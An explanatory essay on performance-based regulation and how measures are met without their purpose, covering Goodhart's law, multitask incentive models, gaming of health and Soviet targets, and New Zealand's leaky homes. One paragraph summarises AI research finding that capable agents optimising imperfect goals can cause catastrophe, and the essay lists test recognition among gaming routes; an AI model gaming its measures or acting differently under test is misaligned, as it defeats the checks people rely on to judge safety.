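# Writing safety outcomes that cannot be met by gaming the measurement

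## What is an outcome standard, and where does measurement enter it?

An outcome standard is a rule that states the required result and leaves the method to the regulated party. Legal writers usually call it a performance standard. For example, under a limit on sulphur dioxide from a chimney, the operator may burn cleaner fuel, fit a filter or run the plant for fewer hours, so long as emissions stay under the limit. A design standard, by contrast, states the method, material or equipment that the party must use, such as a particular type of valve.

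Outcome standards date back at least to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a builder to make a house's walls solid and a shipwright to make a ship tight. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) cites this example. The article summarises a 2002 Harvard workshop of regulators and academics and remains a good source for the basic vocabulary. Governments now write outcome standards for buildings, vehicle emissions and hospital care, and both governments and companies have begun to set similar thresholds for AI systems. An official can enforce such a rule only by checking whether the result was achieved, so nearly every outcome standard contains or relies on a measurement.

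### Loose and tight, measured and predicted, near and far

Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead's main example is vegetation beside railway track. A regulator could require that it "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", or that it stay at least three feet from the track. Both are outcome standards because the railway can choose whether to mow, spray or lay gravel, but the second specifies the result more tightly. An inspector can check the three-foot distance with a tape measure, but has to judge whether vegetation is a fire hazard, which gives both the inspector and the railway discretion.

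Real rules of both sorts exist. The federal regulation, as printed in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49*, forbids vegetation that becomes a fire hazard "to track-carrying structures", which is looser about distance but narrower about what it protects. The Maine Legislature's *Railroad right-of-way* (1993) requires railways to keep flammable material at least 7 feet from the outside rail. The distance rises to 25 feet where the railway has caused a fire in the previous five calendar years, or where a fire on its land could reach homes and other valuable property. The drafters had to specify that "distance" means horizontal distance, since 7 feet measured along a 45-degree bank would clear only about 5 feet of horizontal ground. They also gave the state's forestry director, or an authorised forest ranger, the final decision on what counts as flammable, so applying the rule still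 requires some judgement.

A regulator may also measure performance or have to predict it. A monitor in a smokestack can record emissions continuously. Nobody can observe the rate of meltdowns at one nuclear plant, so the regulator relies on a computer simulation, which covers only the scenarios its builders thought of. One workshop participant worried that this invites "legitimate self-delusion," in which firms choose and interpret their models so that their own plans look safe, when a disinterested analyst would find problems.

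Outcome standards also differ in how close the stated target is to the final purpose. An aviation rule could require airlines to prevent injuries from crashes, or it could require aircraft to have enough engine power to climb quickly to cruising altitude. The engine-power rule is much easier to check, but it leaves airlines less freedom and protects passengers only to the extent that engine power prevents crashes. The three-foot rule for vegetation similarly assumes that a spark will not carry further than three feet. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead note that regulators sometimes understand such relationships poorly, which makes it hard to choose the right number even when everyone can measure it.

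### Rules about planning

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output. Design standards apply when the firm acts, and outcome standards apply to its output. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and fix neither the method nor the result. They require the firm to study its own risks, write procedures to control them and keep records. US food safety rules work this way. A meat processor must list the hazards at each stage of production, identify the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, and state how it will check the limit and respond to a breach. The firm chooses the limits, though inspectors may review the plan and take samples.

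The same railway rulebook that covers vegetation shows why a regulator might turn to this approach. Long welded rails buckle in heat and pull apart in cold. The first federal track standards, in 1971, simply required railways to install welded rail at a temperature that prevented both. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Safety Standards* (1998), the agency thought by 1979 that this provision gave "little guidance" and was "difficult to enforce", and it deleted the provision in 1982. In 1998 the agency began regulating welded rail again, this time by requiring each railway to write and follow its own procedures for installing, inspecting and maintaining it. The track workers' union objected that the new provision gave the agency no means of dealing with a railway that ignored its own plan.

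A committee of the US National Academies later sorted all these rules by whether they require means or ends, and by whether they address one cause of a problem or the problem as a whole. The examples below come from *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese, 2019), a presentation of the committee's report.

| | Aimed at one cause | Aimed at the whole problem |
|---|---|---|
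| Means | Install a particular type of valve | Establish and carry out a safety management programme |
| Ends | Limit sulphur dioxide emissions to a set level | Avoid a transportation accident |

Outcome standards are in the bottom row, but the categories are not sharply separated. US rules for passenger trains, for example, require a type of car that crumples to absorb a crash and also specify how much of the impact it must absorb. Where only one known method can achieve a required result, an outcome standard gives the firm no more freedom than a design standard would.

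### From purpose to consequence

Six things connect the harm a legislature wants to prevent with the penalty a firm may face: the purpose; the outcome statement, which puts the purpose into words; the measure, which stands in for the outcome; the test procedure, which produces a value of the measure; the threshold, which separates acceptable values from unacceptable ones; and the consequence. A proxy is something measured in place of the result the rule is about.

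Child-resistant packaging is a simple example. Its purpose is to stop small children from poisoning themselves with medicines and household chemicals. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has to pursue this purpose through outcomes because, under its regulations, it "shall not prescribe specific packaging designs" (eCFR). The outcome statement, according to CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, is that a package must be significantly difficult for children under five to open and relatively easy for adults. The measure is the share of a test panel that opens the package. Under the procedure in force in 1995, testers gave packages to 200 children aged 42 to 51 months, in pairs, and after five minutes showed any pair that had not finished how to open them (Federal Register, 1995). The thresholds are that at least 85% of the children must fail to open the package in the first five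 minutes and at least 80% in the full ten, while at least 90% of adults must open it within five. The consequence is that a manufacturer may not use a failing package for a product that requires special packaging.

A gap can open at every link:

- Purpose to outcome statement. A cap that resists children protects them only if adults put it back on. Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, recounts that the early containers were so hard to open that frustrated adults left the aspirin bottle open, which increased the risk of poisoning.
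- Outcome statement to measure. The panel shows whether children can open an unfamiliar package in ten minutes. A child at home has weeks, and may have watched a parent open the same bottle every morning.
- Measure to test procedure. The result depends on who sits on the panel. A child of four and a half falls under the outcome statement but is older than anyone in the 1995 test. The adult panel caused more trouble. According to the EPA, the US environmental regulator, which follows the same protocol for pesticides, the revised test replaced the existing adult panel with 100 people aged 50 to 70, so that more people would buy and properly use the packages. Coglianese describes the early standard as one for child resistance alone, but the EPA's account implies that an adult test already existed and used the wrong adults.
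- Test procedure to threshold. On a panel of 200, 30 children may open the package in the first five minutes and it still passes.
- Threshold to consequence. The legal result attaches to the package as tested. The test has no bearing on a cap that sits loose on a bathroom shelf.

Proxy satisfaction occurs when a party meets the measure but the result the measure stands for does not follow, whether or not anyone intended this.

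### Why governments prefer outcome standards anyway

US presidents have favoured outcome standards for decades. President Clinton's 1993 order, *Executive Order #12866* (White House), directed agencies to "specify performance objectives" where feasible, rather than the manner of compliance. President Obama repeated the instruction in an order printed in the Federal Register (2011). The 1993 order was still in force in February 2025, when another order in the Federal Register (2025) amended its definition of an agency. *Revised Circular A-119*, from the White House budget office (OMB), also cites a trade statute under which agencies should base standards on performance criteria rather than design criteria when appropriate.

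The reasons for using outcome standards are mostly economic. A firm usually knows its own plant better than a regulator does, so it can find the cheapest way to reach the required level, and firms with different equipment can use different methods. An outcome standard also rewards a firm that invents a better method, which a design standard may forbid. The rule can stay in place as technology changes and new hazards appear. Small firms do not always welcome this freedom, because finding a method costs money and some would rather have instructions.

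These arguments are good, but they are theoretical. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead found no systematic study comparing outcome standards with other kinds of rule, after searching the literature and asking both their workshop participants and an international mailing list. Coglianese has since called the superiority of outcome standards "largely theoretical, even conjectural", and the National Academies committee also found little systematic evidence about the merits of different designs. When draft White House guidance described performance standards as "often superior", Ganesh Sitaraman and Shelley Welton called the statement astonishing because of this lack of evidence, in The Regulatory Review's *OMB Should Promote Evidence-Based Regulatory Design* (2023).

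The lack of a comparison is not evidence for design standards either. Some workshop participants called prescriptive rules a "fig leaf", since a regulator can specify every part of a product without learning how safe the whole product is. Coglianese urges caution about outcome standards but does not reject them. The problems he lists are litigation, which flexibility has not prevented; fraud and gaming; "teaching to the test"; and tunnel vision, where a rule achieves one goal while undermining another. For example, the original US air bag test used dummies the size of an average adult man, and air bags that passed it endangered children and smaller adults. Coglianese concedes that any kind of rule can have these problems, but he argues that combining a narrow target with a free choice of method makes some of them more likely, especially where officials cannot monitor the result.

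The track rules of 1998 suggest why that last condition matters. The railway industry asked the Federal Railroad Administration not to cite certain defects as long as the track was performing safely. The agency refused, partly because a dangerous defect might not be discovered until a train derailed. But it was enthusiastic about a different performance-based test, which measures how well track holds its rails the correct distance apart. After trials on nearly 500 miles of track, it judged this test more consistent than inspecting the wooden crossties and fasteners by eye. The agency could run the test before an accident, whereas "performing safely" might mean only that no accident had happened yet.

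### Error, gaming and fraud

A measure can also mislead because of what people do with it. Fraud and gaming, which Coglianese puts under one heading, need different remedies, and both differ from honest error.

Track inspectors who judge crossties by eye make honest errors because their training and experience differ and a tie's condition is not always visible. They sometimes condemn a sound tie, which wastes the railway's money, and sometimes pass a weak one, which can cause a derailment. The trials showed that better instruments help reduce these errors.

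Gaming means changing behaviour or records because of the measure, in a way that defeats its purpose. From 1982, US railways could designate little-used lines as "excepted track", free of most safety requirements, provided that trains kept to 10 miles an hour, included no more than five cars of hazardous material and were not "revenue" passenger trains. Inspectors found that some railways lifted the designation just long enough to run an excursion train or a longer string of hazardous cars and then restored it, so their paperwork could be accurate throughout. Some railways also reasoned that the word "revenue" let them carry passengers free of charge. The agency responded by requiring ten days' notice before a railway lifted the designation and by changing "revenue" to "occupied".

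Fraud involves a false statement or concealment. A railway that knowingly files a false inspection report commits a crime, and rewriting the track standards would not make the report true, so regulators have to rely on detection and punishment. The same pressure can lead to both fraud and gaming, as school testing shows. In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese cites the prosecution of about a dozen Atlanta educators for cheating, but he is more worried by the complaint that schools teach children how to score well on tests instead of teaching the subject.

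It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Honest mistakes tend to fall on both sides of the truth, so a run of errors that all favour the regulated party is grounds for suspicion. It is not proof, because people who deceive themselves about a safety model tend to err in the same direction without lying. In both gaming and fraud, the motive comes from the measure itself, which is why a measure can become less reliable once consequences depend on it. Economists call this tendency Goodhart's law.

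How can a regulator write an outcome standard, and check compliance, so that a party cannot meet the measure without achieving the outcome? Which of the methods that have worked for buildings, diesel cars and hospitals would also work for a threshold on AI risks?

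## Why can a measure be met without its purpose?

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. He first stated it as an aside about the money supply.

The Bank wanted to restrain inflation but could not set it directly, so it watched the quantity of money, which seemed to move with incomes and prices. Its two main measures were M1, which was narrow, and M3, which was broader and included interest-bearing deposits. In 1970 Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett estimated how much money people and firms would hold at given incomes and interest rates, and found a fairly stable relationship for both measures. The Bank made M3 its preferred indicator. As Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997), the Bank also used the result to argue for abolishing the ceilings on bank lending, since a stable relationship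 meant that it could control the money supply through interest rates alone.

The ceilings ended in 1971, along with a cartel that had fixed banks' interest rates, and the relationship for M3 then broke down. Hacche's Bank research paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, tested equations fitted to data from 1963 to 1971 against the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten, and in eight the error was statistically significant. For M1, only two of the ten errors were significant. Banks had begun to compete for large deposits by offering higher interest rates, so M3 grew much faster than incomes. At times a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, describes much of M3's growth as artificial, though he accepts that there was also a real boom. In February 1971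 he had warned colleagues that M3 would be misleading after the reform and recommended M1 instead.

Goodhart stated the general point at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He had noticed that in most developed countries the relationship failed most clearly for whichever measure of money the central bank chose to rely on. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, on the auditing of British universities.

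Strathern's wording covers every measure, whereas Goodhart's describes a tendency and concerns a relationship between two things, such as M3 and incomes. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the relationship can be real while it lasts, but it depends on the institutions of the time, which a new policy may change. The law also does not require dishonesty. According to Goodhart and Hacche, M3 became misleading as a side effect of British banks competing for business. A regulator who finds that a measure no longer tracks its purpose therefore cannot conclude that somebody gamed it.

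Some measures remain good even when they become targets, despite Goodhart's law. Davies, in the essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections is also a good measure of progress against the disease. Davies concludes that people should target the thing they care about, and that trouble starts when they target something they merely believe is related to it. This advice is sensible, but a regulator cannot always follow it, as with nuclear meltdowns. Even the smallpox figure depends on local officials reporting cases, and an official whose job depends on a low number has a reason to underreport.

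Goodhart observed a pattern without explaining it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that several mechanisms are called Goodhart's law. One matters especially for regulated firms. A firm has limited time and money, and the regulator can measure only part of what the firm should spend them on.

### An agent with several tasks

The standard model of this problem began as an attempt to explain why many employers paid fixed wages instead of tying pay to performance, even where they could measure output well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, proposed that rewarding measured output can lead employees to neglect their other duties. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid by test scores may neglect their students' curiosity and creative thinking.

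In their simplest case, a homeowner hires a building contractor, who divides attention between two activities. The first, *t*₁, covers courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which nobody can measure. The second, *t*₂, is finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, perhaps with some error. The homeowner pays α*x* + β, where *x* is measured timeliness, β is a fixed fee and α is the strength of the incentive, which the homeowner must choose.

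Holmstrom and Milgrom make these assumptions:

- The contractor's personal cost depends only on total attention, *t*₁ + *t*₂, so an hour of one activity is exactly as tiring as an hour of the other.
- The contractor does not dislike all work. Up to some total, which can be called *T*, working is pleasant or at least costs nothing. A contractor on a fixed fee will therefore still put in *T* hours, and will divide them however the homeowner asks.
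- The unmeasured activity is essential. If *t*₁ is zero, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner, however quickly the contractor finishes.

Under these assumptions the best value of α is zero, which means a fixed fee with no bonus for timeliness. If α is positive, the contractor earns more by moving an hour from detail to speed, which takes no extra effort. The contractor therefore moves every hour, *t*₁ falls to zero and the job is worthless. If α is negative, the contractor spends no time on speed and works fewer than *T* hours in total. If α is zero, the homeowner gets *T* hours in the best possible split. The result holds even if the contractor does not mind risk, so it does not depend on the older argument that performance pay exposes workers to bad luck.

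The model gives such an extreme answer because the two activities are perfect substitutes for the contractor. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula, for an agent who does some of each task. The best reward for the measured task rises and falls with

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it. If the tasks compete for the agent's time, *C*₁₂ is positive and the reward should be weaker; if doing one makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the reward should be stronger. So the case for weak incentives depends on whether the tasks compete or help each other. A reward for inspecting valves could improve safety generally if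 inspectors notice other faults on their rounds, or reduce it if the rounds leave them no time to investigate anything.

An employer can also change the job itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can benefit from giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest, with weak incentives. Measuring quality more carefully also makes a reward for quantity less dangerous, and they note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely.

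Their evidence for the theory is suggestive. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. The theory can explain this difference, because a franchisee gains or loses from the long-term condition of the business and so has a reason not to neglect it. But they fitted the theory to facts already known, and they acknowledge a rival explanation for their main example, which is that home renovation plans change so often that a deadline clause might be useless anyway.

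The model assumes that a contractor on a fixed fee will do a decent job because some work is pleasant. This assumption is the hardest one to apply to regulation. A firm that would spend nothing on safety without a penalty will also spend nothing under a weak one, so a strong penalty on an incomplete measure may be better than no penalty. The model supports weak consequences only where the party already has some reason to do the unmeasured work, such as professional pride or fear of being sued.

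### Ten hours of safety work

To see the size of the effect, suppose a safety engineer has ten hours a week. The engineer spends some of them on routine equipment checks, which the regulator counts, and the rest on searching for unlisted hazards, which nobody can count. Let safety equal the square root of the product of the hours spent on each activity. As in the contractor's case, the result is zero if either activity gets no time.

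At first the engineer spends five hours a week on equipment checks and five looking for other hazards, so safety is √(5 × 5) = 5. The regulator then starts rewarding equipment checks, and the engineer moves to nine hours of checks and one hour on other hazards. Safety is now √(9 × 1) = 3. The regulator's figure has risen by 80%, but safety has fallen by 40%.

| Hours counted | Hours not counted | Regulator's figure | Safety |
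|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's version, the engineer would move all ten hours, because any reward makes a counted hour more valuable than an uncounted one. An engineer who stops at nine must have another motive, perhaps conscience. The table also shows that the damage accelerates. The first hour moved reduces safety by about 2%, and the last eliminates all that remains.

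### Can a gamed measure still do good?

People who defend targets often reply that some distortion is acceptable if it draws attention to a neglected problem. The same arithmetic supports them in some cases. If the engineer had begun with one hour of checks and nine of looking for other hazards, a reward that moved the split to five and five would have raised safety from 3 to 5. A reward may also increase the total amount of work. If the engineer responds by working twelve hours, nine of them on checks, safety is √(9 × 3), or about 5.2, which is slightly higher than before the reward even though a larger share of the week goes to checks.

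Theoretical work on AI, where designers have to train systems on imperfect measures of what they want, reaches a similar conclusion. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a proof that an agent with limited capabilities can improve on the status quo by pursuing some imperfect goals. Under the same assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its goal is specified in astronomical detail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. Which form applies depends on how common extreme errors in the measure are compared with extremely good results. If extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores belong mostly to cases where the measure is badly wrong.

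The objection is right that gaming alone does not show that a measure has failed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concedes this and recommends that designers validate a measure under the pressure it will face. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, go further for statistical prediction. A statistician who knows how much it costs people to manipulate their data can choose a formula that allows for the manipulation in advance, but regulators rarely know that cost.

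They also rarely know whether a particular measure is doing net good, because they can't tell from its value. The engineer who reduced safety to 3 and the one who raised it to 5.2 both report nine hours of checks.

### What a met target can hide

In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood built a theory of targets around this ambiguity. They studied the English health service, where the government published hospitals' results and could dismiss managers who missed their targets.

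The performance a government cares most about can be divided into parts it can measure well, parts it can measure only badly, and parts for which it has no usable data. Beyond these is everything the government has given a lower priority. A good measure works like a dial, while a bad one is more like what earlier researchers called a tin opener. It may reveal that something needs investigating, but it will sometimes raise a false alarm and sometimes miss a real problem. To govern by targets, a government has to assume that the measured part can stand for the whole, which is a strong assumption even when everyone is honest.

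It also has to assume that gaming will stay rare, and how rare it is depends on who provides the service. Bevan and Hood describe four types of provider. "Saints" may not share all the government's goals, but they volunteer their own failures. In 2000, a London hospital trust suspended its heart and lung transplants after two runs of bad results, before the government had withdrawn its status as a transplant centre. "Honest triers" broadly share the goals and neither draw attention to their failures nor manipulate the figures. "Reactive gamers" also share the goals, but they game the system when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Bevan and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients and who seemed able to stop when he had good reason to think he was under suspicion.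 Shipman is an odd example of gaming because he was not responding to a target, but he shows how well a determined person can adapt to scrutiny.

Bevan and Hood do not estimate how many providers belong to each type, and the mix may change. Managers who report honestly notice that they may lose money or their jobs if they miss a target, while those who game it keep both. Bevan and Hood compare this change to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good, and suggest that a system can start with mostly honest providers and end with mostly gamers.

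When a provider reports that it has met its target, there are four possibilities. It may have done all its work well, including the work nobody measures. It may have done the measured work properly but neglected something unmeasured. It may have produced the right number in a way that defeats the target's purpose. During the 2005 election, for example, a voter told Tony Blair that many family doctors' practices would not book appointments more than 48 hours ahead because they had a target to see patients within 48 hours. Finally, the provider may have missed the target and concealed the failure by exploiting a vague definition or inventing figures.

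A government that does not know which type of provider it is dealing with cannot tell from the report which of these four situations it faces. Collecting the same figure more often will not help, because all four can produce it every time, so the government needs another source of information.

### Ratchets and thresholds

Basing a target on past performance gives people a reason to hold back. For some sixty years, Soviet planners set production targets for every state enterprise, and they tended to base each year's target on the previous year's output. If a factory with a target of 100 tonnes produces 125, its director earns praise once and then faces a target of 125, which the factory will miss as soon as a machine breaks down. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's summary from 1958: a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". This ratchet effect reduces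 output and keeps planners from learning what the factory could do. It depends on directors expecting to stay in their jobs, because a director who is about to leave has no reason to worry about next year's target.

A threshold effect arises when everyone faces the same fixed target. Those below it have a reason to improve, but those above it can let their performance slip towards it without penalty, so results crowd around the target. The target can also penalise the wrong organisation. A hospital that treats nearly all its patients within a month but leaves a few waiting far past the deadline may score worse than one where everyone waits until just before the deadline.

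Each obvious remedy worsens the problem that the other solves. If planners base each factory's target on its own past output, a good factory can no longer do just enough to meet a common target, but it has a stronger reason to hide what it can do. If they set one target for everyone, hiding becomes pointless, but good factories go back to doing just enough to meet it. Raising the target also has limits. Courty, Heinrich and Marschke (2011) argue in *Setting the Standards* that a higher standard increases effort, but that large or constant increases may lead people to give up or look for unproductive ways to raise the number.

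Their main example, US job-training programmes, suggests one such way. A programme's measured result depends on the staff's effort and on how employable the clients already were, and caseworkers know much more about the clients than the government does. A caseworker can therefore improve the job-placement rate by enrolling people who are likely to find work anyway, which may leave out those who would gain most from training. The programme may then achieve very little even if every placement in the record is genuine.

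### Six routes to proxy satisfaction

These accounts suggest six routes to proxy satisfaction, which can occur together.

- *Neglecting what is unmeasured.* The party moves effort away from work that nobody measures, as the safety engineer does. Soviet factories that met their output targets with poor-quality goods did the same. An honest trier can take this route without noticing.
- *Recognising the test.* The party, or its product, performs well when it detects a test and differently the rest of the time. The result is accurate, but only for test conditions. A restaurant that cleans its kitchen when an inspection is due is a familiar case.
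- *Choosing what is counted.* The party influences which cases enter the measure, as a caseworker does by enrolling the most employable clients. The figures can be true for every case they include.
- *Altering the record.* The party changes the figure without improving the performance behind it. This ranges from a generous reading of a vague definition to invented data. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a state test in order to improve her own rating.
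- *Stopping at the threshold.* The party does enough to pass and no more, or lets a better result slip back to the line. A manufacturer whose medicine cap just passes the child test gains nothing under the packaging rule by making it harder for children to open. Where this year's result sets next year's target, the party has a further reason to stop.
- *Changing the standard.* The required level moves to suit the performance. A regulated party may bargain for an easy target, and Bevan and Hood cite a claim that this happened with several British public spending targets after 1998. Officials can be tempted too. As *Goodhart's law* points out, authorities that have set a target often want to show that it worked, and they may ignore manipulation so that they can claim a success.

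## Why did buildings that passed the rules leak and burn?

From the early 1990s, builders in New Zealand put up tens of thousands of homes that officials approved but that later leaked and rotted. In London in June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats, and killed 72 people. The local council had certified the tower's new cladding the year before. Both countries had written their main building rules as outcome standards, and in both cases the walls did not meet them.

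### How a performance-based building code works

A performance-based code usually states what it wants at three levels, from the general to the specific. The Department of Building and Housing's *New Zealand Building Code Clause E2 External Moisture* has this structure:

- *Objective.* Protect people from illness or injury that could result from moisture entering the building.
- *Functional requirement.* The building must provide "adequate resistance" to moisture getting in and accumulating.
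- *Performance criterion.* Roofs and exterior walls must "prevent the penetration of water that could cause undue dampness" or damage parts of the building.

None of these contains a number, but a separate clause on durability required the structure to last 50 years and the cladding 15, as Easton (2010) summarises it in *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*.

A builder could show compliance in two main ways. The national regulator, then called the Building Industry Authority, published "acceptable solutions", which specified materials and construction details. The local council had to accept any design that followed one. Any other design was an "alternative solution". The owner had to show that it would work, and the council had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that it would. The regulator could also publish a verification method, a test or calculation that was enough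 to establish compliance.

An acceptable solution is a design standard inside an outcome standard. Someone has already decided that the specified design produces the required outcome, so the official only compares the drawings with that design. With an alternative solution, the official has to predict from the drawings how well a wall will withstand years of wind and rain.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

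Before the reform, 19 government departments administered building rules under more than 30 Acts, and councils had their own bylaws. Builders complained that this was expensive and kept out cheaper methods. The Building Act 1991 replaced these rules with one national code, which came fully into effect on 1 January 1993. The Act also allowed owners to hire private building certifiers to do much of the checking that councils had done. In *Best Practice Regulation*, Mumford (2011) cites Peter May's 2003 study of the leaky buildings in calling the regime a uniquely pure case of performance-based regulation, because building rules in other countries had stayed quite prescriptive.

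House design changed at about the same time. Buyers wanted a "Mediterranean" look, with smooth plaster walls, balconies and no eaves. Leaving out the eaves also allowed a bigger house on a small plot. Builders covered the timber frame with monolithic cladding, which is fibre cement, stucco or polystyrene with a continuous coating. These walls were often face-sealed, so they relied on the outer skin alone to keep water out. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the timber behind the skin was often untreated from 1995 onwards.

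A traditional wall is designed to cope with some rain getting in. Eaves keep most of it off, metal strips called flashings direct water away from windows and joints, and whatever gets through can drain or dry out. Treated timber resists rot in the meantime. A face-sealed wall with no cavity has no such backup, so water that enters through a crack stays there. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, point out that the industry dropped these protections one at a time, for different reasons, expecting each change to do no harm.

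In February 2002 the regulator asked three people, led by Don Hunn, to investigate. In *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002) described large sections of framing that had rotted within two years of construction, and warned that some balconies could collapse. They also had records of 287 houses that a private firm had inspected for prospective buyers. About 60% of the houses let in an unacceptable amount of moisture. Critics said the sample was unrepresentative, but it was one of the few pieces of research available.

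### How the walls got approved

The verification method for moisture had nine lines on the walls, windows and doors of houses, and most of those lines referred to one test standard for weathertightness. Building products could also be accredited under an official scheme, and councils had to accept its decisions. By 2002 the regulator had accredited only 11 products, and none was a cladding. Manufacturers said the process was slow and expensive and brought them no commercial benefit.

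Councils instead accepted a less demanding document, an appraisal from the Building Research Association of New Zealand (BRANZ), an industry research body that appraised products for a fee. BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems. Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific testing for rain penetration behind these appraisals, and the ones they reviewed did not mention the official test standard. The code applied to the finished wall, but a typical certificate covered only the product, stating that it would meet the code, or contribute to meeting it, if people designed, installed and maintained it as instructed. That condition was hard to meet on a site with fifty subcontractors, where some crews fitted windows without any flashings.

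Inspection could have caught some of this, but the Act did not require any particular inspection. Few officials looked at the flashings before the cladding covered them, and several told the investigators that the fees they could charge would not cover the cost of doing so.

Officials also had reasons to give less attention to moisture. The code gave detailed recipes and criteria for structural strength but was vague about moisture, so officials shifted their checking towards structure. Some councils assessed their staff by how many consents they issued in the minimum time and by the average length of an inspection. Neglecting what is unmeasured is the first of the six routes to proxy satisfaction, and here the people checking did it as well as the people building. Designers, like officials, could neglect moisture without lying to anyone, because councils accepted drawings with very little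 detail about keeping water out. Many designers worked only to that threshold.

### How much did it cost?

Estimates of the damage vary by a factor of more than a hundred. Hunn and colleagues roughly estimated that repairs to apartments alone would cost NZ$120–240 million over ten years. They assumed that half of the 1,200 to 2,400 apartments built each year with monolithic cladding would need repairs, at NZ$20,000 each.

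In the best-known estimate, from 2009, the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) put the number of failing homes built between 1992 and 2008 at 22,000 to 89,000. Layton explains that the usual figure of NZ$11.3 billion is the cost, in 2008 dollars, of repairs and associated transactions for a "consensus" forecast of 42,000 homes. The top of the range came from an expert panel that included homeowners' representatives and building surveyors. According to Building Today, the panel expected 80–100% of homes with monolithic cladding to fail within 15 years, which officials considered an overstatement. Easton reports a still higher estimate.

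| Estimate | Homes | Cost per home (NZ$) | Total (NZ$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunn and colleagues, apartments only | 6,000–12,000 | 20,000 | 120–240 million |
| PwC consensus | 42,000 | about 270,000 | 11.3 billion |
| Expert panel | 89,000 | about 260,000 | almost 23 billion |
| Highest reported by Easton | 110,000 | 300,000 | 33 billion |

The number of homes explains only part of the gap, because the cost per home also rose more than tenfold between the first estimate and the second. All these figures depend on forecasts of how many walls will fail, since nobody can know what is behind the plaster without cutting into it.

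Layton also objects to using NZ$11.3 billion as the cost of the 1991 reform. Building prices roughly doubled between 1991 and 2008, so the sum is about NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices. Discounting lowers it further because the repairs came years after the reform, and some homes would have leaked under the old rules anyway. Zuccollo and Hensen report that his adjusted figure is about NZ$1.4 billion, which a productivity gain of 1.8% a year from the new regime would have offset. Nobody has shown that this gain occurred. Even if it did, the benefits would have been spread thinly over everyone who bought a building, while a minority of owners faced ruinous bills.

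### Bad wording or bad checking?

When the investigators reported in September 2002, the responsible minister, George Hawkins, blamed the checking. In a statement printed in Scoop's *Building report 'sobering' says Minister* (2002), he said the good news was that no building that complied with the code had yet leaked. He presented this as a finding of the investigation, but Hunn and colleagues emphasised that builders could make weathertight buildings and mostly did.

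Mumford agrees that the damaged houses did not comply, and concludes that the officials who approved them judged wrongly. This is true, but almost by definition. The code required walls to keep out water that could cause damage, so a wall that let in water and rotted broke the code, however well or badly the code was written. A bad building would also break a code that said only "buildings must be good". So the fact that no compliant house leaked cannot show that the wording was adequate.

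The case against the wording is that it gave officials too little to judge a wall by before it was built. In an addendum of October 2002, Hunn and colleagues wrote that officials had no definitive or quantifiable criteria for moisture and durability, unlike for most other parts of the code, so their decisions were bound to be subjective and inconsistent. Hunn and colleagues also criticised the objective for mentioning only illness and injury, and wanted it to cover loss of amenity and the building's long-term durability too. The official handbook stated that the controls did not protect an owner's economic interests, but many owners took a code compliance certificate to mean that their house was sound.

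There is also evidence that loose wording alone did not cause the leaks. Large housing companies that used standard, well-tried designs generally avoided leaks under the same code. Similar walls also failed in North America. More than half of about 800 low-rise apartment complexes built in Vancouver between 1980 and 1995 leaked. North Carolina had so much trouble with one kind of face-sealed cladding that in 1996 it adopted rules requiring drainage inside the wall. Hunn and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to blame the performance-based approach, and found almost universal support for keeping it.

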